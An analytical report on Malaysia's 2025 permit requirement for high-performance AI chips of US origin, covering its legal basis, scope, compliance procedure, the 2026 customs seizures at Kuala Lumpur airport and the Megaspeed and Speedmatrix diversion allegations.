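# Malaysia's 2025 permit rule for AI chips: reception, implementation and effectiveness

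## July 2025: what the rule requires and why Malaysia made it

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a permit requirement for high-performance artificial intelligence (AI) chips of US origin. Data centres use such chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, to train and run AI models. The requirement took effect immediately and applies when the chips leave Malaysia or pass through it on the way to another country. It was meant to stop US-restricted chips from reaching China through Malaysia.

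MITI announced the rule in a three-paragraph press statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The legal detail is in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), or "the Directive", which the Strategic Trade Controller, the official in charge of Malaysia's export controls, signed the same day. The two texts are not fully consistent, and the differences affect how much the rule can do.

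### How chips reach China through a third country

The US government began restricting sales of high-performance AI chips to China in 2022 (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Sellers need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). It then began to judge applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, but only for shipments from the United States. It kept the presumption of refusal for re-exports, meaning goods sent on to China from another country.

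US law therefore still applies to a chip after a Malaysian company has lawfully bought it, but is harder to enforce. American officers can open a crate in Los Angeles, but once it is in Malaysia they depend on Malaysian officers, who before July 2025 had no permit requirement aimed at such chips. This makes it easier to commit diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country that the rules do not allow.

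A criminal case in California illustrates the method. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, over exports by their company, ALX Solutions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped*, the firm sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders (companies that arrange transport for others) in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the supposed recipients paid for the goods. Companies in Hong Kong and China did, including one payment of $1 million in January 2024. Investigators say that a December 2024 shipment carried a false label and that the defendants' phones held messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia. Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) reported that the goods included Nvidia's H100, a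 chip made for AI work. No court had tested the complaint's allegations when prosecutors announced them.

Malaysian law distinguishes three ways in which such goods can leave, and MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, a guide to the law of that name, gives the definitions:

- **Export** means taking goods out of Malaysia by land, sea or air, or loading them for that purpose.
- **Transit** means bringing goods into Malaysia from abroad in order to take them out again, on the same vessel or aircraft or on another, whether or not anyone unloads them. A foreign ship that merely sails past under international law is exempt.
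- **Transshipment** means taking goods off the vessel or aircraft that brought them and loading them for departure, under a single transport document that covers the whole journey.

A control on exports alone would cover a server that a Malaysian firm buys, stores for a month and then sells abroad, but not a pallet that spends one night at the airport between two flights. The pallet is in transit, and also in transshipment if one air waybill covers both legs.

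### The pressure on Malaysia

Trouble first came from Singapore, where police raided several premises on 26 February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off and charged three men with fraud the next day. On 3 March the home affairs and law minister, K Shanmugam, said that the American suppliers Dell and Supermicro had sold servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025). He said only that the servers might contain Nvidia chips. He could not say whether they stayed in Malaysia, since Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders", and he had asked Malaysia and the United States for help. Ten days later prosecutors put the value of the transactions at US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves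 US$390m of transactions* (2025).

The case has grown since. By July 2026 prosecutors were pursuing four firms and four executives. Chua reported their allegation that between November 2023 and February 2025 three of the executives had told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that companies in the Aperia Group would be the servers' end users. Police also barred the disposal of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. Hess (2026) reported in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* that Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, pleaded not guilty. In November 2026 a fifth person, the company director Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges in a case that AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) linked to 917 servers. All of these charges concern fraud or its proceeds, so prosecutors can use documents in Singapore to prove lies to suppliers and do not have to establish where the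 servers ended up.

Malaysia's answers in 2025 did little to settle that question. On 6 March the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the upper house of parliament that there were no findings or reports of Nvidia chips moving from Singapore to Malaysia, according to Bernama's *No Finding, Report On Malaysia's Link In Nvidia Chip Fraud Case*. Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025) later reported that he had also said investigators had no evidence of the servers reaching the Malaysian data centre that had supposedly bought them. If Shanmugam was right that the servers crossed the border, either they left Malaysia again or nobody there had kept track of them.

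In an interview with the Financial Times published on 24 March, Tengku Zafrul said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that American officials wanted the servers to go to the right data centres and not "suddenly move to another ship". He had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules.

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. They planned to take the finished models home, according to SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025). MITI opened an inquiry. In a statement on 18 June, carried in Bernama's *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips*, it conceded that servers with Nvidia chips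 were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. It also said that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions within that law, but advised companies to respect other countries' export controls.

The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported a year later that the inquiry had found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced semiconductors. This finding was almost inevitable, because the engineers had reportedly moved data and models while the chips stayed in place.

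News of a direct threat to Malaysia's own supply followed on 4 July. *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025), a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today, reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to the two countries. Officials planned to pair it with the formal repeal of the "AI diffusion rule", a worldwide system of chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration. The draft would let companies headquartered in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping without a licence for some months, and it included exemptions to protect the packaging plants in Southeast Asia on which chipmakers rely. The rule was not final, but Malaysia was in the middle of a data-centre boom, with Oracle among the large investors, and a licence requirement would have let Washington control the boom's pace.

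MITI made its announcement ten days later. The press statement does not mention the American draft, and no document proves that the draft prompted the announcement, but the timing and the minister's own account of US demands strongly suggest a connection. On 15 July, Tengku Zafrul was still telling reporters that Malaysia had no evidence of large-scale chip smuggling and that its data centres explained the surge in demand, Free Malaysia Today reported.

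### From the Strategic Items List to the catch-all control

Malaysia based the rule on an existing law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010 (STA). Parliament passed the STA to carry out a 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution that requires all states to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them.

The STA normally controls goods through the Strategic Items List. Under sections 7 and 9 of Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the minister adds goods to the list by an order in the government gazette, and nobody may then export, transship or bring them in transit without a permit, whatever the exporter's intentions. A new edition of the list had come into force on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the announcement, and according to MITI, servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods.

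Section 12 of the STA, the catch-all control, covers unlisted items, but only when someone knows, or has reason to believe, that the item will or may be used in a "restricted activity". The STA defines this as either any activity that supports the development, production, use, storage or spread of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activity.

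Under the Directive, anyone who intends to move a listed type of chip and knows or reasonably suspects a link to a restricted activity must notify MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days in advance. If the Secretariat allows the movement, the person applies for a permit and attaches the manufacturer's export-control classification of the chip and a re-export licence from the country of origin. The licence requirement ties the Malaysian permit to American law, since BIS would have to issue the licence for a US chip bound for China.

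A person who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). The maximums are halved if the offender acted without intent or knowledge. At the March 2025 exchange rate, the largest corporate fine was about US$4.6 million, a little over one per cent of the sum at issue in the Singapore case, so the prison term is probably the stronger deterrent.

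Malaysia used the catch-all control even though listing the chips would have covered every shipment. MITI said the measure would close "regulatory gaps" while it reviewed whether to list them. Speed must have mattered too, because the Controller can issue a directive without a ministerial order in the gazette. MITI's *Announcements* (2025) show that the Controller had already used section 12 for ball bearings in December 2024, in terms nearly identical to those of the chip Directive. The chip Directive's wording about weapons seems to have been carried over from this template.

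### Which chips the Directive covers

The two main categories in the Directive's annex are 3U090, which covers the chips themselves, and 4U090, which covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain them. Shipping the chips inside servers therefore doesn't avoid the rule. The remaining codes cover goods from other categories, such as encryption equipment, that reach the same performance. Baker McKenzie observed in a note on the Directive that 3U090 mirrors 3A090, the US category for advanced computing chips. An exporter who has classified a chip under US regulations has therefore already done most of the work of classifying it under Malaysia's.

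Two measurements decide whether a chip falls under 3U090. Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it multiplies:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, measured in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Each step counts as two operations, and datasheets normally count both, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It covers smaller chips that are powerful for their size, which a buyer could combine in large numbers. In MITI's text as updated on 8 December 2025, a chip falls under 3U090 if it meets any one row of this table.

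| Part of 3U090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

In the annex's example, a chip has a TPP of 4,800, exactly the threshold, if it performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16) or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8). If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

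An imaginary data-centre chip might have a datasheet that advertises 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second "with sparsity", a technique that gains speed by skipping zeros. That gain doesn't count under the annex. If the chip runs half as fast without it, the TPP is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, which is more than three times the threshold, so the chip is controlled whatever its size.

By contrast, a hypothetical gaming card that performs 200 trillion operations a second would not be controlled. Its TPP is 3,200, which on a chip of 400 square millimetres gives a density of 8 and satisfies row a.2. But a note in the annex excludes chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. The same chip in a product for data centres would be controlled, as would a gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

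### Two mismatches, and a door left open

The press statement refers to chips "of US origin", but the Directive defines its categories by performance alone. Lawyers soon noticed the difference, and Rahmat Lim & Partners therefore advised companies to check all their products, wherever they came from. The difference matters little for the shipments that worried the US government, since Nvidia's chips fall within both descriptions.

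The other mismatch is central because it affects which shipments the rule covers. According to the statement, "all" exports, transshipments and transits of the chips need a permit. But Section 12, the Directive's legal basis, requires notice only where there is knowledge or suspicion of a link to weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners concluded that, on a plain reading, an exporter with neither has nothing to notify. Baker McKenzie pointed to a difficult case, the sale of chips to a Chinese technology company that wants them for ordinary AI products. US law restricts that sale because of the buyer's country and the chip's power, whereas the Malaysian text is about links to weapons.

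There are arguments for a wider reading. The press statement describes section 12 as covering items that someone will "misuse", as well as those meant for a restricted activity. A Chinese buyer that also does business with weapons makers might come under the second meaning of "restricted activity". And in its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, MITI asks for an assessment form whenever a chip meets the specification, without mentioning weapons at that step. But a press statement does not create a crime, so a prosecutor who charged someone under section 12 would have to show the link that the section names. That could be difficult for a shipment of servers to a commercial AI laboratory.

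Neither document covers imports. The STA governs export, transshipment, transit and brokering, so a company that brought chips into Malaysia for use there needed no Malaysian licence, before or after 14 July 2025. Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming Nvidia shipment and make sure it reached the data centre it was meant for. Malaysia's rule applies only when someone intends to move the chips onward, and it relies on that person to report it.

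## July 2025 to mid-2026: first reactions, official guidance and the cost of complying

Malaysian businesses welcomed the permit rule in its first week, mostly because they expected it to cost them little. On 15 July 2025 Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, said the government had shown it would not tolerate illicit trading, as Khoo Mohd Sani reported in *AI Chip Trade Permit Ensures Malaysia's Compliance, Credibility*. But his members still needed to know "what needs to be reported and what constitutes notification".

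In the same article, Oh Ei Sun, principal adviser at the Pacific Research Center of Malaysia, said that local data centres would be unaffected because the rule did not cover imports. In a research note quoted in The Vibes' *MIDF* (2025), the investment bank MIDF also predicted "zero impact" on data centres unless operators planned to move chips out of Malaysia. The bank hoped the measure would placate Washington while the US government rewrote its own chip rules. Data-centre operators don't seem to have commented publicly.

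A day earlier, Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management had predicted that multinationals would cope easily but small firms and startups without good lawyers might struggle, according to Khoo Mohd Sani's *Trade Permit Requirement For AI Chips Shows Malaysia's Commitment To Transparency*. The economist Geoffrey Williams saw the rule as a negotiating move that improved Malaysia's chances of getting a 25 per cent US tariff lowered.

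The law firm Wong & Partners was more cautious. On 17 July it warned in W.Media's *Malaysia’s chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban* (2025) that data centres were "undoubtedly within the scope of concern". In its view, cloud services or remote data processing for customers abroad could attract scrutiny under the STA. This is hard to reconcile with the Directive itself, which Oh and MIDF read more accurately. The Directive covers the export, transit and transshipment of goods, and MITI's assessment form has spaces for ports and carriers but none for a customer who uses the chips over the internet.

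American officials said little about the rule in public. The Commerce Department, which had drafted restrictions on Malaysia, does not appear to have commented on it. The State Department helped put the rule into practice by co-hosting a workshop in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. The clearest response from Congress was a letter that Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, sent to the commerce secretary on 30 October. Cotton (2025) credited Malaysian officials with cracking down on diversion and strengthening their controls, but still called the country "a high-risk transshipment point" and asked the Commerce Department to act.

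### The Guideline, step by step

MITI linked to a guideline for traders in its announcement of 14 July, but three days later Wong & Partners was still expecting further guidance and a list of frequently asked questions. The Guideline in its first full form answers part of Wong Siew Hai's question. MITI sets out three steps:

1. **Identify the product.** The company compares the chip's technical specifications with the Directive's annex, using the manufacturer's data. If the chip falls below the thresholds, the Directive does not apply and the normal export process does.
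2. **File the AI Chip Assessment (AICA) form.** The company emails it to the Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the movement. It does so if the product meets the specification, and also if it cannot tell whether the product does.
3. **Wait for the decision.** The Secretariat replies by email, saying whether the company needs a permit.

The form runs to six parts for the applicant to fill in.

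| Part | What the applicant supplies |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Name, company registration, address and a contact person |
| Chip | Model, manufacturer, country of origin, quantity, category code, intended use, and whether the country of origin has authorised re-export |
| End user | Name, country and address; whether it is a military body; whether it has been sanctioned or flagged; any documents verifying it |
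| End use | Commercial, research, military or other, with a description |
| Shipment | Export, transit or transshipment; origin, ports, final destination, dates, carrier and any tracking number |
| Declaration | A signed statement that the information is accurate |

Applicants also attach datasheets, the chip's Export Control Classification Number (its code under US export controls) and a US re-export licence "if applicable". They do not have to name the end user's owners, so a Singapore subsidiary of a company in China could complete the form truthfully without disclosing the connection, unless it appeared in the supporting documents.

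The rule applies in free industrial zones and free commercial zones, where customs formalities are lighter and companies make goods or store them in transit. Otherwise, a trader could have moved servers through an airport free zone without involving MITI. The ministry also tells companies to check for warning signs before they file: large deals with new or unknown companies, shell companies as buyers, goods bound for a free zone with no clear onward destination, and more chips than a data centre has an obvious use for.

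The Secretariat explained all this at an online briefing on 12 August and then at the 40-place workshop with the US State Department on 2 October. In its invitation to the workshop, MITI told freight forwarders that the Directive made them legally liable for compliance. Forwarders usually know a cargo from its paperwork, so they have to ask their customers for technical details they may never have needed before.

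### The weapons trigger after the Guideline

The Guideline supports the wide reading of the rule, under which a company must notify MITI of every shipment of powerful chips, whether or not it suspects a link to weapons. MITI says in the frequently asked questions that a chip needs a permit only if it meets the technical parameters, and that the Secretariat will tell the company whether it does after its assessment. None of the warning signs concerns weapons, and the form has no question about weapons of mass destruction. The closest questions are about military users and uses.

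But the offence the Guideline warns of is still a breach of section 12(1), which requires knowledge or suspicion. A month after the announcement, Rahmat Lim & Partners still advised companies to file the form if a product met the specification *and* the shipment might involve a restricted activity. The firm left open whether MITI would insist on notice in every case.

MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025), a presentation that the Secretariat gave in Singapore on 4 November, provides a better argument for the wide reading. It lists two ways the law can reach an unlisted item: the exporter knows or has reason to believe that someone may use the item in a restricted activity, or the authority has informed the exporter. If the authority's notice is enough, the exporter's own knowledge doesn't matter.

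MITI had already used that approach for isocyanates, a group of industrial chemicals. In MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025), dated 12 August, within a month of the chip Directive, the Controller "informs" traders that the chemicals may be used in a restricted activity. Anyone who intends to export them or take them through Malaysia must then apply for a permit. The wording covers every shipment, regardless of what the trader knows about its intended use.

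It did not adopt that wording when it revised the chip Directive on 8 December 2025. Paragraph 3 of MITI's revised text keeps the test of knowledge or suspicion. A prosecutor could point to paragraph 5, which requires "any person" who intends to move the chips to apply for a permit. The defence would answer that a person applies after the authority has decided on a notice, and that paragraph 3 determines who must give notice. The government kept describing the rule broadly. Bernama reported that Tengku Zafrul, in a written reply to parliament in November, again said the rule covered all exports, transits and transshipments.

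The uncertainty matters little for an honest company, because sending the form is far easier than defending a decision not to send it. Wong & Partners told W.Media that exporters could not just plead ignorance. They had to investigate the product, its use and the buyer, and keep the evidence in case of an audit.

The December revision made little visible difference elsewhere. The category codes, the 30-day notice and the documents for a permit all match what law firms had described that summer, and the Directive still carries its original date. The revised Directive does split category 4U090, for computers and assemblies that contain controlled chips, into paragraphs "a" and "b", one for each performance tier of the chips inside, but it covers no additional goods. The annex to the first Guideline had put all these goods in paragraph "a", although its technical note referred to both paragraphs.

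MITI updated the Guideline on the same day, but the procedure seems not to have changed. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the updated version as having the same form, 30-day period and coverage of free zones.

### What a faulty rack would have to go through

Suppose a data centre in Johor has a faulty rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips, and the manufacturer wants it returned to a repair plant in Taiwan. Nobody suspects a link to weapons, but the data centre's lawyers advise following the Guideline.

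The company first classifies the rack, which falls under 4U090 because of the chips inside. The fault doesn't change this, because the Directive uses a chip's theoretical peak performance. Neither the Directive nor the Guideline exempts repairs, and the general permit exemptions that MITI lists are for government and military bodies. The manufacturer can easily supply the classification number here because it is also doing the repair. A company that had bought its servers second-hand might have to keep asking a manufacturer that has no reason to help.

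The company then has to email the form by 2 August for a departure on 1 September. The end-user section is awkward to fill in because the plant in Taiwan will repair the chips but not use them. The sensible answer is probably to name the plant, tick "other" and explain that the rack is going for repair.

If the Secretariat replies that no permit is necessary, the rack can leave once the 30 days are over. If it requires a permit, the STA's general rules apply. The application includes an end-use statement, and the company must first register the person at the importer who will sign it. In May 2025 MITI promised to process applications within five working days, but the Guideline sets no deadline for the assessment that comes first, and a slow assessment would delay the shipment past the 30 days. For a single-use permit, the company has two months after export to file a statement verifying delivery.

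The re-export licence could take longest to obtain, because only the American authorities can issue it. The Directive requires one with every application, but the form requires it only "if applicable". The form's wording must be the workable one, because there is no licence to attach if US law allows the rack to go back to Taiwan without one. When US law does require a licence, MITI's permit depends on the American decision.

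The wait can cost an operator money even when all goes well. Over 30 days, 72 chips could provide 51,840 chip-hours of computing. At an assumed rent of US$2 per chip per hour, an operator that had no spare equipment and could not bring an engineer to the site would lose about US$104,000 in revenue. This is a nuisance for a large operator and might be serious for a small one, much as Innes had predicted.

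Regular exporters can reduce the burden if they have an internal compliance programme, which includes staff training, customer screening and audits. They may then apply for a permit that covers several shipments, though the Secretariat decides case by case. This option matters most for Malaysia's chip-packaging plants. Innes thought the plants might escape the worst of the disruption, but the Directive does not exempt them, so a plant that exported finished chips above the thresholds would face the same procedure as a server dealer. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*, a note on proposed amendments to the STA, describes a "Global Permit" that would combine the two existing kinds of permit for repeat shipments. In November 2025 the Secretariat expected the amendments to take effect in 2026 but had not set a date.

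Relative to the business done in Malaysia, the burden is heaviest for goods in transit. A month's notice is a heavy requirement for a pallet that spends one night at Kuala Lumpur airport, and a lawful shipper can avoid it by using another airport. Such a shift would reduce traffic through Malaysia, so a drop in traffic would not by itself show that diversion had fallen.

Tengku Zafrul acknowledged in parliament in October 2025 that tighter controls on sensitive technology might mean more compliance work and bureaucracy for companies, but said he did not expect Malaysia's overall exports to suffer. His remarks appear in VCCI's *Malaysia tightens control on sensitive tech exports* (2025), a Vietnamese business chamber's copy of a report in The Edge Malaysia. He was probably right about overall exports, since most of the electronics Malaysia exports are nowhere near the Directive's thresholds.

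### No permit figures, and still no listing

By early December 2026 MITI had not published how many assessment forms and permit applications it had received, or how many permits it had granted or refused, so we cannot tell whether companies used the procedure often or hardly at all. Even a count of permits would be hard to interpret without knowing how many chips were in the country, and the government did not know who was importing them. On 1 December Johari Abdul Ghani, by then the trade minister, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

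MITI had not added the chips to the Strategic Items List a year after it promised to review whether they should be included. Listing them would have removed the doubt about weapons. On 17 July 2026 Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of its licensing requirement for "unlisted strategic goods – Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chips".

WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) records the measure as "non-automatic licensing", meaning that approval is not guaranteed. Malaysia justified it under the trade rules' exceptions for security and for protecting life and health, and cited the 2004 Security Council resolution behind the STA. The entry does not mention US export controls. WTO's *Malaysia #11043 (v.1)* (2026) shows that Malaysia reported bearings, another group of unlisted strategic goods, the same day. Bearings were the subject of the Controller's December 2024 directive.

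Malaysia's legal records match the notification. In April 2026, the latest amendment to the Strategic Items List in MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* was still the one that took effect on 2 June 2025, before the Directive existed. At the end of October, Popular AI still described the Directive and the updated Guideline as the rules in force, and there is no sign that MITI listed the chips in the following weeks.

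MITI has not explained the delay. One possible reason is that Malaysia bases its control list on the European Union's, according to MITI's November 2025 presentation, but took the chip categories largely from American rules. Officials may also have preferred to wait for the new procedure for reviewing and updating the list, which is part of the wider reform of the STA.

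## 2026: airport seizures, the Megaspeed case and the limits of enforcement

Almost a year after introducing the rule, Malaysia announced for the first time that it had stopped a shipment of AI chips for lack of a permit. Customs officers found that shipment at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in June 2026 and another there in October. They suspect that the same smuggling network was behind both, but nobody seems to have been prosecuted by early December. In November, allegations against a Singapore company, Megaspeed, drew attention to chips that had entered Malaysia lawfully and that the government was not tracking.

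### Agencies and penalties

MITI leads enforcement. Its Strategic Trade Secretariat decides on permits, customs officers inspect cargo and the police investigate suspected offences. AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) reports that the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, also named the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator. The central bank could help because payments can identify a buyer whose name is missing from the shipping papers, as in the ALX Solutions case in California.

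Saifuddin said police had opened an investigation under the STA in April 2025, after the United States alleged that smugglers were sending chips through Malaysia. Police were looking at whether the country had become a transit hub and whether local companies had acted as proxies for the real buyers. They report to MITI, which is responsible for responding to the United States. Saifuddin described the inquiries as "layered" and highly complex, and did not say whether police had found any evidence.

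The investigation began three months before the permit rule existed. For shipments from that period, police would probably have to rely on the catch-all control alone, which requires a link to weapons.

The STA's maximum penalties are severe, at ten years in prison and a RM20 million fine for a company, but the same test could also hinder prosecutions over later shipments. The Customs Act 1967 may offer an easier route. In a statement on 13 November 2026, MITI warned that giving customs false information about such goods was a serious offence under that law, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). A prosecutor could then prove that a crate labelled "computer components" held complete servers, without having to address weapons. Singapore's prosecutors have taken a similar approach by charging fraud.

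### The seizures of June and October 2026

Officers found both shipments in the airport's free trade zone, where the rule applies under the Guideline. Both had come from abroad and were bound for another Asian country. The June figures below come from The Straits Times and the October ones from AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The averages are calculated from those figures.

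| | First seizure | Second seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Date of inspection | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | RM52.9 million | about RM49.5 million |
| Average value per server | about RM735,000 | about RM1.65 million |
| Declared as | computer components | electronic components |
| Announced | 26 June | 28 October |

The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, perhaps because they held newer chips or more of them. Neither announcement named the model. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that the airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, would not give further details of the chips' origin or final destination while the investigation continued. China is a plausible destination given the history of the trade, but customs did not name it.

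Aspalila said a syndicate was using Malaysia as a transit point so that the servers would face no restrictions on the next leg. She linked it to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October shipments alone were worth about RM102 million. If both are among the five, the other three were probably small, unless the actual total was well above RM100 million. Customs gave no details of the other cases.

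In each of the two announced cases, customs called in a Malaysian company that had helped arrange the shipment, but did not name it. Officials mentioned no arrests or charges, and there is no sign of any since. A court has therefore not yet decided whether such a shipment needs a permit when nobody suspects a link to weapons. Customs evidently thinks it does, since Zulkifli Muhammad, the customs director who spoke in June, said that sending the servers on would require a permit under the STA and did not mention weapons.

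### How much the seizures reveal

MITI's assessment form could not have exposed either shipment, because people who label servers as components would not notify the ministry 30 days in advance. The officers found the servers by inspecting the cargo. The permit rule gave them a reason to stop goods that MITI had described as uncontrolled a year earlier.

Customs has not said why its officers chose those consignments. They may have had a tip-off, noticed something odd in the paperwork or been lucky. Five days after the June discovery, customs also seized 4,760 vape cartridges worth RM1.19 million hidden in computer casings, The Straits Times reported, and tests found methamphetamine in the liquid. Officers at the airport evidently have reasons besides looking for chips to open computer equipment.

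The reason for the inspections matters because the seizures alone cannot be used to work out what share of illegal shipments customs catches. Only the smugglers know how many shipments they attempted. A rise in seizures could mean better inspection or more smuggling. Customs could get a rough estimate of the share by opening a random sample of consignments declared as computer parts and counting those that held controlled chips, but it does not appear to have published any such figures.

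The share of shipments that customs seizes matters for deterrence. Suppose a smuggler buys a shipment of servers for RM50 million and can resell it for RM75 million. Each delivery earns RM25 million and each seizure loses RM50 million, so the smuggler breaks even if customs catches one shipment in three. If each seizure also brings the maximum corporate fine of RM20 million, the break-even rate falls to about 26 per cent. Five seizures would then wipe out the profit only if the smuggler had attempted no more than 19 shipments.

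The calculation leaves out prison, which might frighten an individual more than any fine. But so far no one has gone to prison under the permit rule, and the main consequence for the owners of the seized servers has been losing them.

### The allegations against Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

US authorities suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based data-centre and cloud services company, of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful technology to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to it, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the firm in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal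 investigation.

Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, is a tenant in data centres in Malaysia. The allegation relevant to the permit rule is that chips Speedmatrix brought into the country later left for China.

The Malaysian government was dismissive at first. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority" (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Two days later he invited anyone with a case to come and inspect. He said he could not see which law the government should apply if Speedmatrix had rented space in a data centre and bought chips for its own use there, but that re-export would need examining (Awani, 2026, *Malaysia sedia bekerjasama dalam siasatan Speedmatrix jika terima permohonan rasmi*,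 in Malay).

On 13 November MITI changed its emphasis, saying that it had never cleared either firm and that its visits to the data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring. It said it was now checking with customs whether any of the chips had left Malaysia and, if so, whether lawfully. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there had "not been any indication" of Megaspeed moving chips out of the country, Teoh reported. Since MITI was still checking, his statement was not a finding in the firm's favour.

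Two days later, Saifuddin said that the United States had complained to MITI about diversion through Malaysia and that police had been investigating since April 2025. This seemed to conflict with the earlier statement by Johari, the minister in charge of MITI, that there had been no formal request. Both could be right if the United States complained about smuggling in general and never formally asked for help with Speedmatrix, but neither minister explained the discrepancy.

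On 16 November the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed their investigation in a joint statement and promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Three days later Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that the authorities would review whether chips brought into or routed through the country had been re-exported in breach of Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The announcement widened the inquiry beyond Speedmatrix to other chips that had passed through Malaysia.

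The review had produced no published finding by 6 December, and neither Malaysia nor the United States appears to have charged Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. The US government put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List in November, but it can do that on suspicion, without a trial. Megaspeed had announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. This could help if someone independent matched the serial numbers of the chips Megaspeed bought with those still in its racks.

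Proof that chips had left Malaysia might not establish a breach of the permit rule, because some could have left before it took effect on 14 July 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month before that date, so much of the hardware was probably already in Malaysia. Malaysia's constitution forbids punishing people under criminal laws made after the act. To prosecute an earlier shipment, Malaysia would need to show a false declaration, a link to weapons or some other offence. The date any chips left could therefore decide the case in Malaysia, but it would matter much less in the United States, whose controls are older.

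MITI also said in its statement that Malaysia did not enforce export controls that other countries imposed unilaterally, though it expected companies to take them into account. Yet under its own Directive, MITI asks applicants for an American re-export licence. This position is easier to defend for imports and for the use of chips inside Malaysia, where the Directive has no effect.

### Importers and end users the government cannot name

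Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users. Because imports need no licence, Speedmatrix could bring in its own servers without telling MITI how many it had. An inspector who later counted 900 servers in a data centre would not know whether the company had imported 900 or 1,000.

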